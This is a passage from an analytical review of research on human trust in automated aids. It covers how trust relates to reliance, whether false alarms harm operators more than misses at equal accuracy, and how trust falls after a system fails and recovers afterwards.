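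Ranes and colleagues tested 17 Army aviators who managed four tasks at once in a simulator. The aviators could hand any task to automation on their own initiative or when prompted, and they completed the Jian trust questionnaire after each of four five-minute trials. Their trust scores did not predict how long they used the automation or whether they followed prompts. They were more likely to follow prompts when they rated their workload higher.

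This result is weak evidence that trust has no effect. A simple correlation across 17 people has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed one of 0.15. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small requires about 350 people.

### Why some studies find much stronger links

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching to an AI's advice. It pooled decisions from all participants, grouped them by the person's last trust rating, and correlated trust with each group's switching rate. Patton's average of 0.15 was calculated differently, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other.

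Averaging decisions in groups removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose people switch 40% of the time at a trust rating of 1, and this rises by five percentage points per rating, to 60% at a rating of 5. The correlation between trust and the five group averages is 1.0. But if each rating is equally common, the correlation between trust and individual decisions is only 0.14. A designer could then use trust to predict the average of thousands of decisions very well, but would learn little from it about what an operator will do next.

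Pooling can also mix differences between people with changes within one person. An operator may rely on a system more when their own trust rises, even if people with higher trust don't rely on it more than people with lower trust. Patton's average compares people with each other, so it can't rule out a link within each person.

Other strong links between trust and reliance may arise because people rated both. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), people's ratings of their own reliance rose by 0.63 points for each additional point of trust. Someone who tends to give high ratings would score high on both, however much they actually relied on the system.

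The weak correlations may understate the link between trust and behaviour. Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. If 80% of the variation in trust scores and 60% of the variation in behaviour were real, a true correlation of 0.22 would appear as about 0.15. Random error on this scale would not reduce a strong correlation to 0.15. Participants in an experiment also often use the same system, so their trust may vary less than it would across a fleet, which could weaken the correlation further.

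### What else could explain reliance

Self-confidence could also explain how much people use automation, because they may turn to it when they trust it more than they trust themselves. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence, both in a warehouse task and in a search for hostile ships. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, however, self-confidence predicted neither compliance nor reliance. The results may differ because Patton's participants chose whether to use the automation, while Wiczorek and Meyer's aid was always on.

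The evidence on workload is mixed. In one of Patton's experiments, how hard people felt they were working affected their use of automation, but her review of earlier research found that workload had no consistent effect on the link between trust and dependence. Jeevanandam and Jain built a separate model of each of 16 drivers from repeated ratings of trust, risk and workload. For most drivers, trust, perceived risk or both best explained when they used the automation, and workload did so for only one. However, the drivers had no second task to keep them busy. Jeevanandam and Jain also assumed in their modeling that high trust leads to use, so a good fit does not show that trust was the cause.

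Operators who are held accountable or have no alternative may comply with a system whether or not they trust it. If a captain orders the watch to answer every sonar alarm, officers who distrust the sonar will comply as often as those who trust it. The correlation between trust and compliance would then be zero, even if trust would strongly affect compliance among officers who were free to choose.

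Dependence may also affect trust. Patton cites an early suggestion by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to trust it. Several studies in her review found that trust statistically accounted for part of the effect of reliability on dependence. But those experiments changed the automation's reliability, not trust, so operators who noticed that more alarms were true might have reported more trust and answered more alarms without one causing the other.

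### An experiment that could settle the dispute

To find out whether trust causes reliance, researchers would have to change trust without changing the value of the system's output. They could give all operators the same sonar, with the same PPV and NPV, but randomly assign them to hear a respected colleague praise or criticise it. Operators would then practise with feedback until both groups gave similar estimates of how often its alarms and silences were right. Without this practice, the colleague's opinion might change behaviour just by changing those estimates.

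The researchers would also randomly vary workload, whether operators had to justify their decisions, and whether they had another way to check for mines. They would measure trust before each block of trials and record compliance and reliance during it, so they could separate changes within a person from differences between people. They would require some operators to follow the aid for a time, to test whether depending on it raises trust.

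If the group that heard praise trusted the sonar more and checked less often when it was silent, despite having the same estimates, trust would affect behaviour separately from those estimates. If trust differed but behaviour did not, the ratings would be poor predictors of what operators do. It might also prove impossible to change trust once operators agree on how often the sonar is right. In that case, trust in a familiar alarm may be little more than an estimate of its PPV and NPV, and researchers could ask operators for those numbers directly.

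## Whether false alarms are worse than misses at equal accuracy

An operator who knew exactly how likely a warning system's alarms and silences were to be correct (its PPV and NPV) would have no reason to mind false alarms more than misses, unless one kind of error did more harm. Yet students in a study by Dixon and colleagues did worse with an aid that gave 32 false alarms than with one that missed 32 failures. If that result holds generally, false alarms do harm beyond making each alarm less likely to be true, and designers should accept some extra misses to avoid them.

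To find out, researchers have to compare two aids that are equally good and differ only in how they err. Both sensitivity (d′) and the share of right answers should be the same. This is easiest when half of the cases are targets, because the researcher can then simply swap the two error rates:

| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Targets missed | 8% | 31% |
| Harmless cases that set off the alarm | 31% | 8% |
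| PPV | 75% | 90% |
| NPV | 90% | 75% |
| Right answers | 81% | 81% |
| d′ | 1.93 | 1.93 |

People should comply less with the false-alarm-prone aid because its alarms are true less often, so lower compliance doesn't show that false alarms are the worse error. Evidence for that would be people also doubting this aid when it is silent, even though its silence is right 90% of the time, while still believing the miss-prone aid's alarms. Lower trust in the false-alarm-prone aid, or worse overall task performance with it, would also be evidence.

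Much of the research does not compare false alarms with misses at equal accuracy. Some experiments include only one kind of error. *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust* (Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2019) cites a driving study by Petersen and colleagues that had false alarms but no misses. Other experiments change the share of alarms that are correct (PPV) and hold constant the share of non-alarms that are correct (NPV), which also changes the aid's overall accuracy. Many researchers do not tell participants about misses, so participants learn of most false alarms but few misses. A difference in trust may then reflect only which errors participants found out about.

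When a hazard is moving, the timing of an alert can affect whether it counts as a false alarm or a miss. An alert that sounds while another car is far away looks false if the car turns off, and one that sounds just before impact may be as useless as a miss. If a researcher calls the early alert a false alarm and the late one a miss, drivers with the "false-alarm" system also get more time to brake. If they drive better, the extra time could be the reason, so the result would be poor evidence that false alarms do less harm than misses.

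### Mirror-image aids in an inspection task

The table above describes two of the four aids that Wiczorek and colleagues tested in their digit-search experiment. (*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a sonar experiment, also held d′ and accuracy constant while moving errors from misses to false alarms.) Lowering the red cue's PPV from 95% to 75% had removed students' reliance on the green "no target" cue, although the green cue was right 90% of the time in both cases. But the change also cut the aid's share of right answers from 92% to 81%, so students might have ignored the green cue simply because the aid was less accurate overall.

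The miss-prone aid helps rule this out. It was just as poor overall, and its red cue was also right 90% of the time, but students used that cue. False alarms therefore seem to have made students doubt the aid's silences, while misses did not seem to make them doubt its alarms. However, Wiczorek and colleagues did not directly compare the two effects. With 15 students in each group, chance may partly explain why one effect was statistically significant and the other was not.

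The asymmetry also had no visible effect on students' performance, as their joint sensitivity with the two 81% aids did not differ reliably. Across both groups, it was 1.64 in the first block with cues and 1.46 in the second, while copying the aid would have given 1.93. Students with the two better aids reached 2.39 at most, while copying would have given 3.03. Students lost more by underweighting every aid than from the direction of its errors.

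Since students had feedback after every trial, the idea that false alarms are easier to notice can't easily explain their doubt about silences. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias matches their own*, also cite evidence that people neglect a false-alarm-prone aid more than a miss-prone one even when both kinds of error look alike. They tested whether people prefer an aid that shares their own readiness to report a target and found no such tendency.

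Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, so any doubt about an aid makes them check for themselves when it is silent. The scoring gave no reason for this fear, since every right answer won 10 points and every wrong one lost 10. But they cite a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in PPV. If this explanation is right, both kinds of error easily damage reliance, but it doesn't follow that false alarms are worse.

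### When nobody announces the misses

In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2014), Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton gave each of 60 students one of four aids with the same sensitivity, about 2.3. The students operated a simulated mining drill by keeping a mouse pointer inside a moving box, which earned 3 points a second. A tone signaled when a cart in a hidden window was supposedly ready. Pressing a key earned 100 points if the cart was ready and lost 50 if it was not.

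| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alarms answered |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 15% | 99% |
| 85% | 10% | 94% |
| 75% | 5% | 95% |
| 67% | 3% | 99% |

The students answered nearly every alarm, and about equally fast, whichever aid they had. How often they opened the window without a tone also did not differ reliably, although the last aid missed a third of the ready carts and the first only 9%. Zuniga and colleagues concluded that the students paid attention to how often the alarm sounded and not to the kind of errors it made.

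Answering every alarm made sense here. If checking the cart took two seconds, a student gave up 6 points of drilling for a chance to win 100, so checking was worthwhile whenever the PPV was above 6%. It was above 50% with all four aids. It is more surprising that the students did not look more often when the aid missed more carts. They knew that it could miss carts, but they could not tell when it had cost them points unless they happened to open the window at the right moment. The experiment is therefore good evidence that false alarms do little harm when they are quick to check, but poor evidence about misses that people know of.

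Misses did far more harm than false alarms in a series of online experiments at Sandia National Laboratories. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people to find a T among ten letters on a cloudy background, where the rest were similar-looking Ls. A simulated machine learning model drew a box around any letter it classed as a T. The participants knew the model could be wrong, but did not learn after each image whether they had answered correctly.

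In the first experiment, 37 people with no model found about 74% of the Ts. In the second, 208 people had a model that was right between 50% and 95% of the time. When the model missed a T, this second group was less likely to find it than the people without a model, even though the second group came from a more dependable pool of workers.

The third experiment comes closest to comparing false alarms and misses at equal accuracy. Matzen and colleagues fixed the model's accuracy at 70%, 80% or 90% for 587 people and varied the mix of errors. People corrected false alarms more often than misses in every mix but one, probably because they had to check only one letter to reject a false alarm but had to search all ten to find a missed T.

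False alarms even seemed to keep people alert. When the model was right 90% of the time, people corrected more of its errors if most of those errors were false alarms. This is the reverse of a cry-wolf effect and fits the view that people grow careless with a system that seldom visibly fails. But the gain was statistically reliable only for false alarms, so it is unclear whether seeing more of them helped anyone find a missed T. Some people never checked the model's answers. Among those whose model made only false alarms, five accepted all or most of the false alarms at 70% accuracy, and eleven did at 90%.

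### The cockpit traffic alert

Wickens, a co-author of Dixon's experiment, found a benefit from more false alarms in a study with Angela Colcombe, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). Student pilots used a joystick to hold a cursor on target while watching a traffic display. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilots had to click on any that would come within three miles. Roughly half of the aircraft did.

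Twelve pilots took part in each of two experiments. The alert was right about 75% of the aircraft in both, but its designers had set a lower threshold in the second:

| Per 80 aircraft | 10 misses, 10 false alarms | 4 misses, 16 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alert's own sensitivity (d′) | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| Pilots' sensitivity with the alert (d′) | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Tracking error | 274 | 245 |

Pilots whose alert system gave more false alarms detected conflicts much better and tracked better, presumably because they had less need to watch the traffic when the alert was silent.

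The evidence that pilots with more false alarms complied less is weaker. Their response times were not reliably different overall, but they were about a second slower when tracking was easy, and also when the alert had a middle level for borderline cases. Wickens and Colcombe interpret this as a mild cry-wolf effect. But when they analyzed responses to true alarms and to missed conflicts separately, compliance and reliance with the two-level alert were both higher at the lower threshold. (Their discussion section reverses the result for reliance.) They had hoped the middle level would help pilots divide their attention, but it brought no general benefit.

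The improvement in detection is also suspiciously large. If pilots in the first experiment had optimally combined the alert with their own judgement, switching to the slightly better alert would have raised their joint d′ from 1.89 to about 2.04, not to the observed 3.38. Wickens and Colcombe think slower responses may have helped, because a conflict becomes easier to judge as the aircraft get closer, but they admit that much of the gain is unexplained. The two thresholds were tested in separate experiments with different pilots, so some of the difference may have come from the pilots themselves.

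Even so, this result and Dixon's could both be right if a moderate number of false alarms does little harm and a large number does a lot. Dixon and colleagues compared two extremes, an aid whose only errors were false alarms and one whose only errors were misses. Wickens and Colcombe compared an aid that made both errors equally often with one that was moderately prone to false alarms, whose alarms were still true about 70% of the time. They warned against applying their result to systems whose alarms are mostly false.

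### The timing of errors

If people remember recent errors best, an experiment in which the misses came late could make misses look worse than they are. Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of timing in *Understanding reliance on automation*. In their experiment, 60 younger and 60 older adults drove a simulated combine harvester with an imperfect collision alarm while doing a second, manual tracking task. The alarm's errors came in the first half of the session, in the second half or throughout.

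In the dissertation *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) found that false alarms and misses led to different patterns of reliance, which also depended on whether the alarm was sounding or silent. People whose alarm had erred recently trusted it less and thought it less reliable. Older adults adapted to the alarm's errors as younger adults did, but took longer.

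According to Zhao and colleagues' summary of the harvester results, false alarms lowered performance on the main driving task, while misses lowered it on the second task. Dixon and Wickens had found a similar split in their drone experiments. Whether false alarms or misses appear worse therefore depends on which task a researcher scores.

Trust ratings are also hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Chancey and colleagues in which false alarms affected trust more than misses did. Zhao and colleagues predicted the reverse for partly automated cars, because a miss can cause a crash, while a false alarm is a nuisance. Their paper describes a planned test with 80 drivers but reports no results.

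### What the meta-analyses add

Meta-analyses have not settled the question, partly because few of the experiments they pooled held accuracy constant. A 2012 FAA technical note by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues found no reliable link between an aid's benefit and its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its alerts that are correct, but the note's 12 studies were too few to rule out a real effect. Rein and colleagues recommended further work on PPV and returned to the subject in *Meta-analysis of the Effect of Imperfect Alert Automation on System Performance* (2013). *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) pooled 30 studies, but it examined what affects trust in general.

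Schuler's 2024 analysis of 22 pooled studies is more useful here. Acceptance of silences rose with NPV (the share of silences that are correct) at least as steeply as unchecked compliance with alarms rose with PPV (the share of alarms that are correct). People were therefore at least as sensitive to misses as to false alarms. These averages cannot show whether false alarms also make people doubt silences, as Dixon and colleagues claimed.

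### What decides the answer

Which is worse depends largely on how hard it is to check the raw data. Suppose an operator judges 100 images, half of them with targets, using the two aids in the first table. The false-alarm-prone aid sounds for about 62 images. If the operator checks those and trusts the other 38, the operator misses about 4 targets. To do as well with the miss-prone aid, the operator has to trust its 38 alarms and search the 62 images that didn't trigger one.

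False alarms are easier to tolerate than misses when the alarm marks a spot on the image, because checking that spot takes only a glance, while a full search took Matzen's unaided participants about five seconds. False alarms did not have this advantage in Dixon's study, where the alarm marked nothing and students had to read the same gauge whether or not it sounded.

Which error is worse depends partly on the operator's other work, because the two disrupt it differently. A false alarm interrupts that work at a moment the operator does not control, while an operator who knows the system misses events must keep looking away from other work to check for them. An operator who can pause that work may prefer the interruptions. One who is steering through a narrow channel may be unable to handle interruptions, but may be equally unable to keep watching for misses.

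The number of false alarms added for each miss avoided depends on the base rate. When half of the cases are targets, a designer can trade misses for false alarms at roughly one for one. In the sonar example, one object in a hundred on the open seabed is a mine. Lowering the threshold from high to medium there avoids 17 misses per 10,000 objects but adds about 396 false alarms, or about 23 for each miss avoided. Lowering it again adds more than 200 for each miss avoided. When targets are this rare, equal accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a threshold, and experiments at a 50% base rate poorly predict how operators would respond.

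Misses are also harder to catch when targets are rare, because a system is nearly always right when it gives no alarm. In *The message matters*, a study of simulated cancer screening in which few images contained a cancer, people missed more cancers when a computer aid advised against recalling the patient than when it advised a recall.

If the sonar operator answers every alarm, moving from the high to the medium threshold is worthwhile when hitting a mine is more than 23 times as bad as a needless stop, which it surely is for a ship. The higher threshold therefore makes sense only if operators will stop answering alarms or don't have time to answer them.

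### An experiment on what remains

Nobody has yet shown whether false alarms are worse than misses when people know about the misses and can check for both errors equally easily. Researchers could test this with three equally sensitive aids: one that mostly misses targets, one with an even mix of errors, and one that mostly gives false alarms. Including the even mix would let them see whether harm rises steadily with false alarms or only at the extreme. Half of the participants would learn of each miss immediately, and the other half would not. Within each group, checking an alarm would take half the people as long as searching an image with no alarm, and the rest a fifth as long.

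That makes 12 groups. Each would need about 64 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. The total, 768, is fewer than Matzen and colleagues tested across their online experiments. Everyone would also do a second task. The researchers would score both tasks together and compare each person's total with the best that person could have achieved with that aid, estimated from their performance without one. This comparison would account for the fact that people should comply less with an aid prone to false alarms and rely less on one prone to misses. It would also correct for the slightly higher accuracy of the evenly mixed aid.

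If people with the false-alarm-prone aid fell furthest short even when they knew of every miss and checking took equally long, false alarms would be worse in themselves. If the gap appeared only when misses went unannounced, it would be because people judge an aid by the errors they see. If the gap reversed when alarms became quick to check, the effort of checking would matter more than the kind of error. The researchers would need to repeat the test with targets in only 1% or 2% of images, because an aid that suits people when half of the images contain a target may be useless when hardly any do.

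## What one serious failure does to trust, and how trust recovers

Lee and Moray tracked how failures changed trust from trial to trial in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992). Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or automatically. Yang, Schemanske and Searle summarise the results in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). Participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked, then fell sharply when a pump failed to respond properly on trial 26 and again on trial 40.

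Lee and Moray fitted a model in which trust after each trial depended on trust after the trial before, on the plant's output and on whether a fault had occurred. Without the plant's output, a simple version is

D = φ × (previous D) + b × F

where D is how far trust is below its normal level, and F is 1 if a fault occurred on this trial and 0 if not. The immediate loss of trust from a fault is b, and φ is the share of any earlier loss that carries over to the next trial.

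Suppose that in this model a fault immediately lowers trust by 1 point on a ten-point scale (b = 1), and three quarters of any loss carries over to the next trial (φ = 0.75). Five trials after a single fault, about a quarter of the loss remains. If the fault returns on every trial, the losses build up until trust is 4 points below normal, and it stays there while the faults continue.

Muir and Moray used a similar plant in *Trust in automation* (1996). Any sign that the automation was incompetent lowered operators' trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators used the automation they trusted and watched it less. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the experiment with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), and their results did not match the original. However, they were testing Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops, in which it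 begins as faith in the machine and later depends on experience of it. The drop in trust after a fault is better supported, since several other experiments have found it.

### The Beta model

Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang have since developed a model that keeps a running score of a system's successes and failures. It treats trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, which statisticians use to describe uncertainty about a proportion. The distribution has two parameters, α for good experience and β for bad. They change after each use:

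- After a success, α rises by wₛ.
- After a failure, β rises by w_f.

Predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

trust = α ÷ (α + β)

The starting values of α and β represent the operator's opinion of the system before using it. If w_f is larger than w_s, a failure counts for more than a success.

Suppose that a sonar operator starts with α = 3 and β = 2, and that wₛ = 1 and w_f = 3. (These values are only for illustration.) The sonar succeeds ten times, fails once and then succeeds five more times.

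| Point in the series | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| After ten successes | 13 | 2 | 0.87 |
| After one failure | 13 | 5 | 0.72 |
| After five more successes | 18 | 5 | 0.78 |

The failure wipes out more than half of what the ten successes added, and the next five successes win back less than half of the loss. If T is trust just before the failure, the number of successes needed for a full recovery is

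[T ÷ (1 − T)] × (w_f ÷ wₛ)

which comes to about 20 here. If the operator had seen 100 successes before the failure, trust would have fallen by less than 3 points in 100, from 0.98 to 0.95, but a full recovery would have taken 155 successes. A long good record therefore makes the drop smaller and the recovery longer.

In this form of the model, every failure adds the same w_f, however severe it is. The order of events does not matter either, so the same 15 successes and one failure would leave trust at 0.78 whether the failure came first or last. In Lee and Moray's model, a recent fault lowers trust more than an old one, so experiments on the timing of failures can help to choose between the two models.

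### How often failures come

Yang and colleagues measured how each success or failure of an aid affected people's trust in it. Their 75 participants first studied 150 pictures. In each of 40 trials, participants then saw two pictures and chose the one they had studied. The aid recommended one of the two, and participants made a final choice. They learned whether that choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

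On average, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points and a right one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. These changes did not differ reliably in size between the three groups, but trust ended at 57 with the poorest aid, 74 with the middle one and 82 with the best. The poorer aids apparently lost trust because they failed more often, not because each failure did more damage.

Yang and colleagues conclude that failures affect trust more than successes do. A single failure does affect trust more than a single success, but this doesn't show that people give failures too much weight. Suppose an operator's trust in an aid is 80 and the aid is right 80% of the time. The aid succeeds four times for every failure, so for trust to stay at 80, each failure has to lower it four times as much as each success raises it. The Beta model produces this ratio even when it gives successes and failures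 equal weight (wₛ = w_f). In the experiment, failures changed trust about three times as much as successes did, a ratio that could easily occur in someone who weighs the two equally.

The final ratings are better evidence of a bias against failures, because they were 6 to 13 points below the aids' actual accuracy. But a person who rates their trust at 74 doesn't necessarily think the aid is right 74% of the time.

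The same number of failures can also reduce trust by different amounts, depending on whether the failures are alike. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) reports a study in which 54 people each solved six puzzles with a robot arm that failed during the second, fourth and sixth. Each time, the arm froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. Some participants saw the same failure three times and others saw one of each. Trust fell less among those who saw the same failure repeated.

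This makes sense if people learn what to watch for. A sonar that fails only among boulders is easier to work with than one that fails equally often in unpredictable places. Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite work by Nesset and co-authors in which the first failure lowered trust more than later ones did.

### Whether the operator could have done better

People in the picture experiment chose an answer before they saw the aid's advice, so Yang and colleagues could tell whether the advice had led a participant to correct a mistake or make one.

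| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

Good advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a person's mistake but by only 1.2 when the person had been right already. Bad advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when people gave up a right answer to follow it and by 4.2 when they had been wrong anyway, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Experts can do more of the task unaided, so the same failure might lower an expert's trust more than a beginner's.

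Bad advice also reduced people's trust less if they had ignored it and got the answer right (by 3.7 points instead of 5.0). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the aid was equally wrong in both cases. Another possible explanation is that participants who chose to ignore the advice trusted the aid less to begin with, so they had less trust to lose.

### How grave the failure is

In *Failure Is an Option*, Morales Garza (2018) exposed 64 participants to robot failures, including some that threatened them or damaged property. Each participant stood across a table from a large two-armed robot as it packed groceries. The robot packed eight items correctly and failed three times. In one failure, it either threw an object at the participant or waved a box close to them. In another, it either pushed the whole bag of groceries to the floor or crushed a packet of crisps. In the third,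 it struggled to pick up a box of cereal, which gave the participant a chance to help.

People who saw the groceries fall rated their trust at 4.87 out of 10, compared with 5.92 for those who saw only the crisps crushed. Whether the robot threw an object or only waved a box made no significant difference to this rating. Morales Garza suspects that both were alarming, and 53 of the 64 participants did move away. But everyone experienced one or the other, so the experiment can't show how much trust people lost from being threatened at all. Each of the 16 combinations of conditions also had only four people, and the groceries did not belong to the participants.

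The harm a failure does and what it reveals about a system's abilities may affect trust differently. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 326 people watch videos of a robot that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. This rating was their score, counted as negative if they bet on the coin, so scores ran from −5 to +5.

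| What the first video showed | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| The robot pushed the bottle but could not pick it up | −3.40 |
| The robot froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 |
| It put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| It put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| It put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 |
| It put the bottle in the bin | +1.31 |

Throwing away a stapler is arguably a worse mistake than leaving a bottle on the table, but it lowered the robot's trust score much less. Some participants explained that the robot had at least shown it could pick things up. They were betting on whether it would succeed next time, so its skill mattered more to them than the harm it had done.

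The evidence for a difference between the failures is weak, because the difference was no longer statistically significant after Violette and colleagues corrected for running several tests (p rose from 0.034 to 0.068). The flask result is also hard to interpret because 42% of that video's viewers thought the robot had succeeded.

Harm can still affect how operators use a system. If a sonar misses a mine and the ship sinks, other crews might still think that the sonar misses one mine in ten, but realise that a miss is far worse than they had imagined. They would then have good reason to check the raw picture more often. An observer might put this down to a loss of trust, although the crews' opinion of the sonar's accuracy had not changed.

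### When the failure comes

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied both the severity and the timing of an AI's mistake in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. They asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. An AI classifier then judged 14 images. For most participants, it made one mistake, a false alarm about a harmless image, and the mistake came first, last or at a random point. A separate group of volunteers had sorted the possible mistakes into severe and mild. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

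Trust averaged 3.03 in the groups assigned severe mistakes and 3.27 in those assigned mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild one did. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

The result is evidence against a simple tally like the Beta model, which would predict the same trust no matter when the mistake occurred. It fits Lee and Moray's model better, because people who saw the mistake last had no later successes to restore their trust. In the harvester experiment by Sanchez and colleagues, people also trusted an alarm less if its errors were recent.

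Still, the evidence that timing matters is modest. Only the military groups showed significant differences between individual conditions, and those that Freel and colleagues list are between a late severe mistake and either a mild mistake or none. They list no significant difference between late and early severe mistakes, the comparison that would test timing most directly. When they left out the groups that saw no mistake, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08). They also cite an experiment by Rossi and colleagues in which a robot's severe errors damaged trust more at the beginning than at the end.

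Early and late failures may do harm in different ways. An early failure can put people off before they have seen the system work, so they use it less and have fewer chances to change their minds. That could not happen in Freel's experiment, because everyone had to view all 14 images.

### Apologies, explanations and renewed success

Trust can recover without any apology. In Violette's experiment, all participants watched two successful videos after the first one. By then, 95% bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. When the robot failed and then succeeded within the first video, the change in score did not differ reliably from the change after a success without a failure.

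People who had seen only a failure in the first video still scored lower at the end than everyone else (3.88 compared with 4.58). The robot's record alone could explain this gap, since these people had seen it succeed in two of three attempts, while the others had seen it succeed every time. Someone who started with no opinion (α = β = 1) and gave successes and failures equal weight would estimate the robot's chance of success at 60% after one failure and two successes, and at 80% after three successes.

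Researchers have also tested what a machine can say to restore trust after it fails. Tabatabaei and colleagues review this work and conclude that explanations, apologies and promises to do better have been the most effective. Specific explanations worked better than general admissions of failure. Promises are riskier. In one experiment they restored more trust than an explanation did, but in the experiment by Nesset and co-authors, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

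In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises as ways for a robot co-worker to repair trust after repeated mistakes. Denials were consistently the least effective, and none of the four fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy.

Tabatabaei and colleagues tested three ways for their puzzle-solving robot to respond to its own failures. It either carried on as if nothing had happened, apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, or named the fault and apologised. In the last version, it also corrected misplaced or dropped pieces. People rated the robot higher when it acknowledged the failure in either way, particularly after it had misplaced or failed to grip a piece. Both acknowledgements included an apology, so the comparison can't separate the effect of apologising from that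 of admitting a fault.

Explanations may do less to restore trust when the failure is serious. Freel and colleagues cite an experiment by Correia and co-authors in which explanations were largely ineffective when a robot's error had serious consequences. By contrast, in an experiment by Lane and colleagues, robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking permission regained more trust than robots that asked first or did nothing. But a machine can correct only the mistakes it detects, so a sonar can't repair trust this way when it misses a mine and doesn't detect the error.

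These results are mostly short-term. Freel, Violette and Morales Garza each measured trust within a single session, and even Lee and Moray's experiment lasted only three days. These studies can't show whether an operator would still be wary a month after a failure, or whether an apology would still have any effect by then.

Restoring trust is also not always desirable. Suppose a failure reveals that a sonar works badly in shallow water. An apology that returned the crew's trust to its old level would lead them to rely on the sonar too much. Repeated success is a better basis for trust because it is evidence of how well the system works, as long as the successes come in the conditions where it failed.

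### Whether a single catastrophe destroys trust

In the Beta example, trust was 0.87 before the failure. A single failure would need more than 11 times the weight of a success to push trust below 0.5, and a full recovery would then take more than 70 successes. The model allows this, but the experiments above did not find losses that large. Even after a late, severe mistake, average trust in Freel's classifier was 2.72, not far below the middle of the scale.

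People's behaviour is often even more forgiving. Half of Morales Garza's participants experienced the threatening failure first, then saw the robot damage the groceries, and finally had the chance to help it pick up the cereal. Of these 32 people, 19 placed the box directly under its gripper, compared with 26 of the 32 who had the chance to help before seeing the other failures. The earlier failures evidently put some people off, but most were still willing to reach towards a robot that had just thrown something at them or waved a box near them.

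Freel and colleagues cite an experiment by Parasuraman and co-workers in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. Morales Garza describes a study by Robinette and colleagues in which every participant followed a guide robot's instructions during a simulated emergency, and people forgave or ignored the robot's malfunctions within minutes.

Operators may keep using an automated system simply because they were already using it, so continued use doesn't prove continued trust. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), disturbances made the plant harder to control by hand, yet very few operators switched to automatic control, even when staying with manual control led to a catastrophic failure. Their choice could have looked like distrust of the automation, but they may only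 have been confident in themselves or slow to change.

The larger weakness is that nobody could die in these experiments. Participants in Violette's study risked $2 per bet, and Freel's risked nothing. Unlike a pilot or a mine-hunting crew, people in a laboratory can also assume that the researchers will keep them safe, which might explain why some reached towards a robot that had just frightened them. The results are therefore good evidence that people can forgive a startling or costly failure, but weak evidence about how they would respond to one that killed their colleagues.

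Better evidence would come from operators whose trust and behaviour researchers had measured both before and after a real accident. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why such evidence is hard to get. In October 2018 and March 2019, an automatic flight control system repeatedly pushed down the noses of two of the aircraft, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. Regulators then grounded the MAX, Boeing changed the software and the FAA required new pilot training. A pilot who trusted the aircraft after it returned to service might have forgiven the old system or simply believed the new one was safer. Polls of passengers would not settle which, since they don't decide when to override the automation.

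Researchers could partly separate these explanations by comparing MAX pilots with colleagues at the same airlines who flew older 737s, using surveys and flight records from before the first crash, between the two crashes and after the grounding. Data from the months between the crashes would be the most useful, because pilots knew that an aircraft had been lost but were still flying the original system. The same approach would suit test drivers after a fatal crash, or naval crews after accidents such as the drone boat collisions of 2025, provided that someone had measured their trust and intervention rates beforehand.

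## Whether laboratory findings hold among working operators

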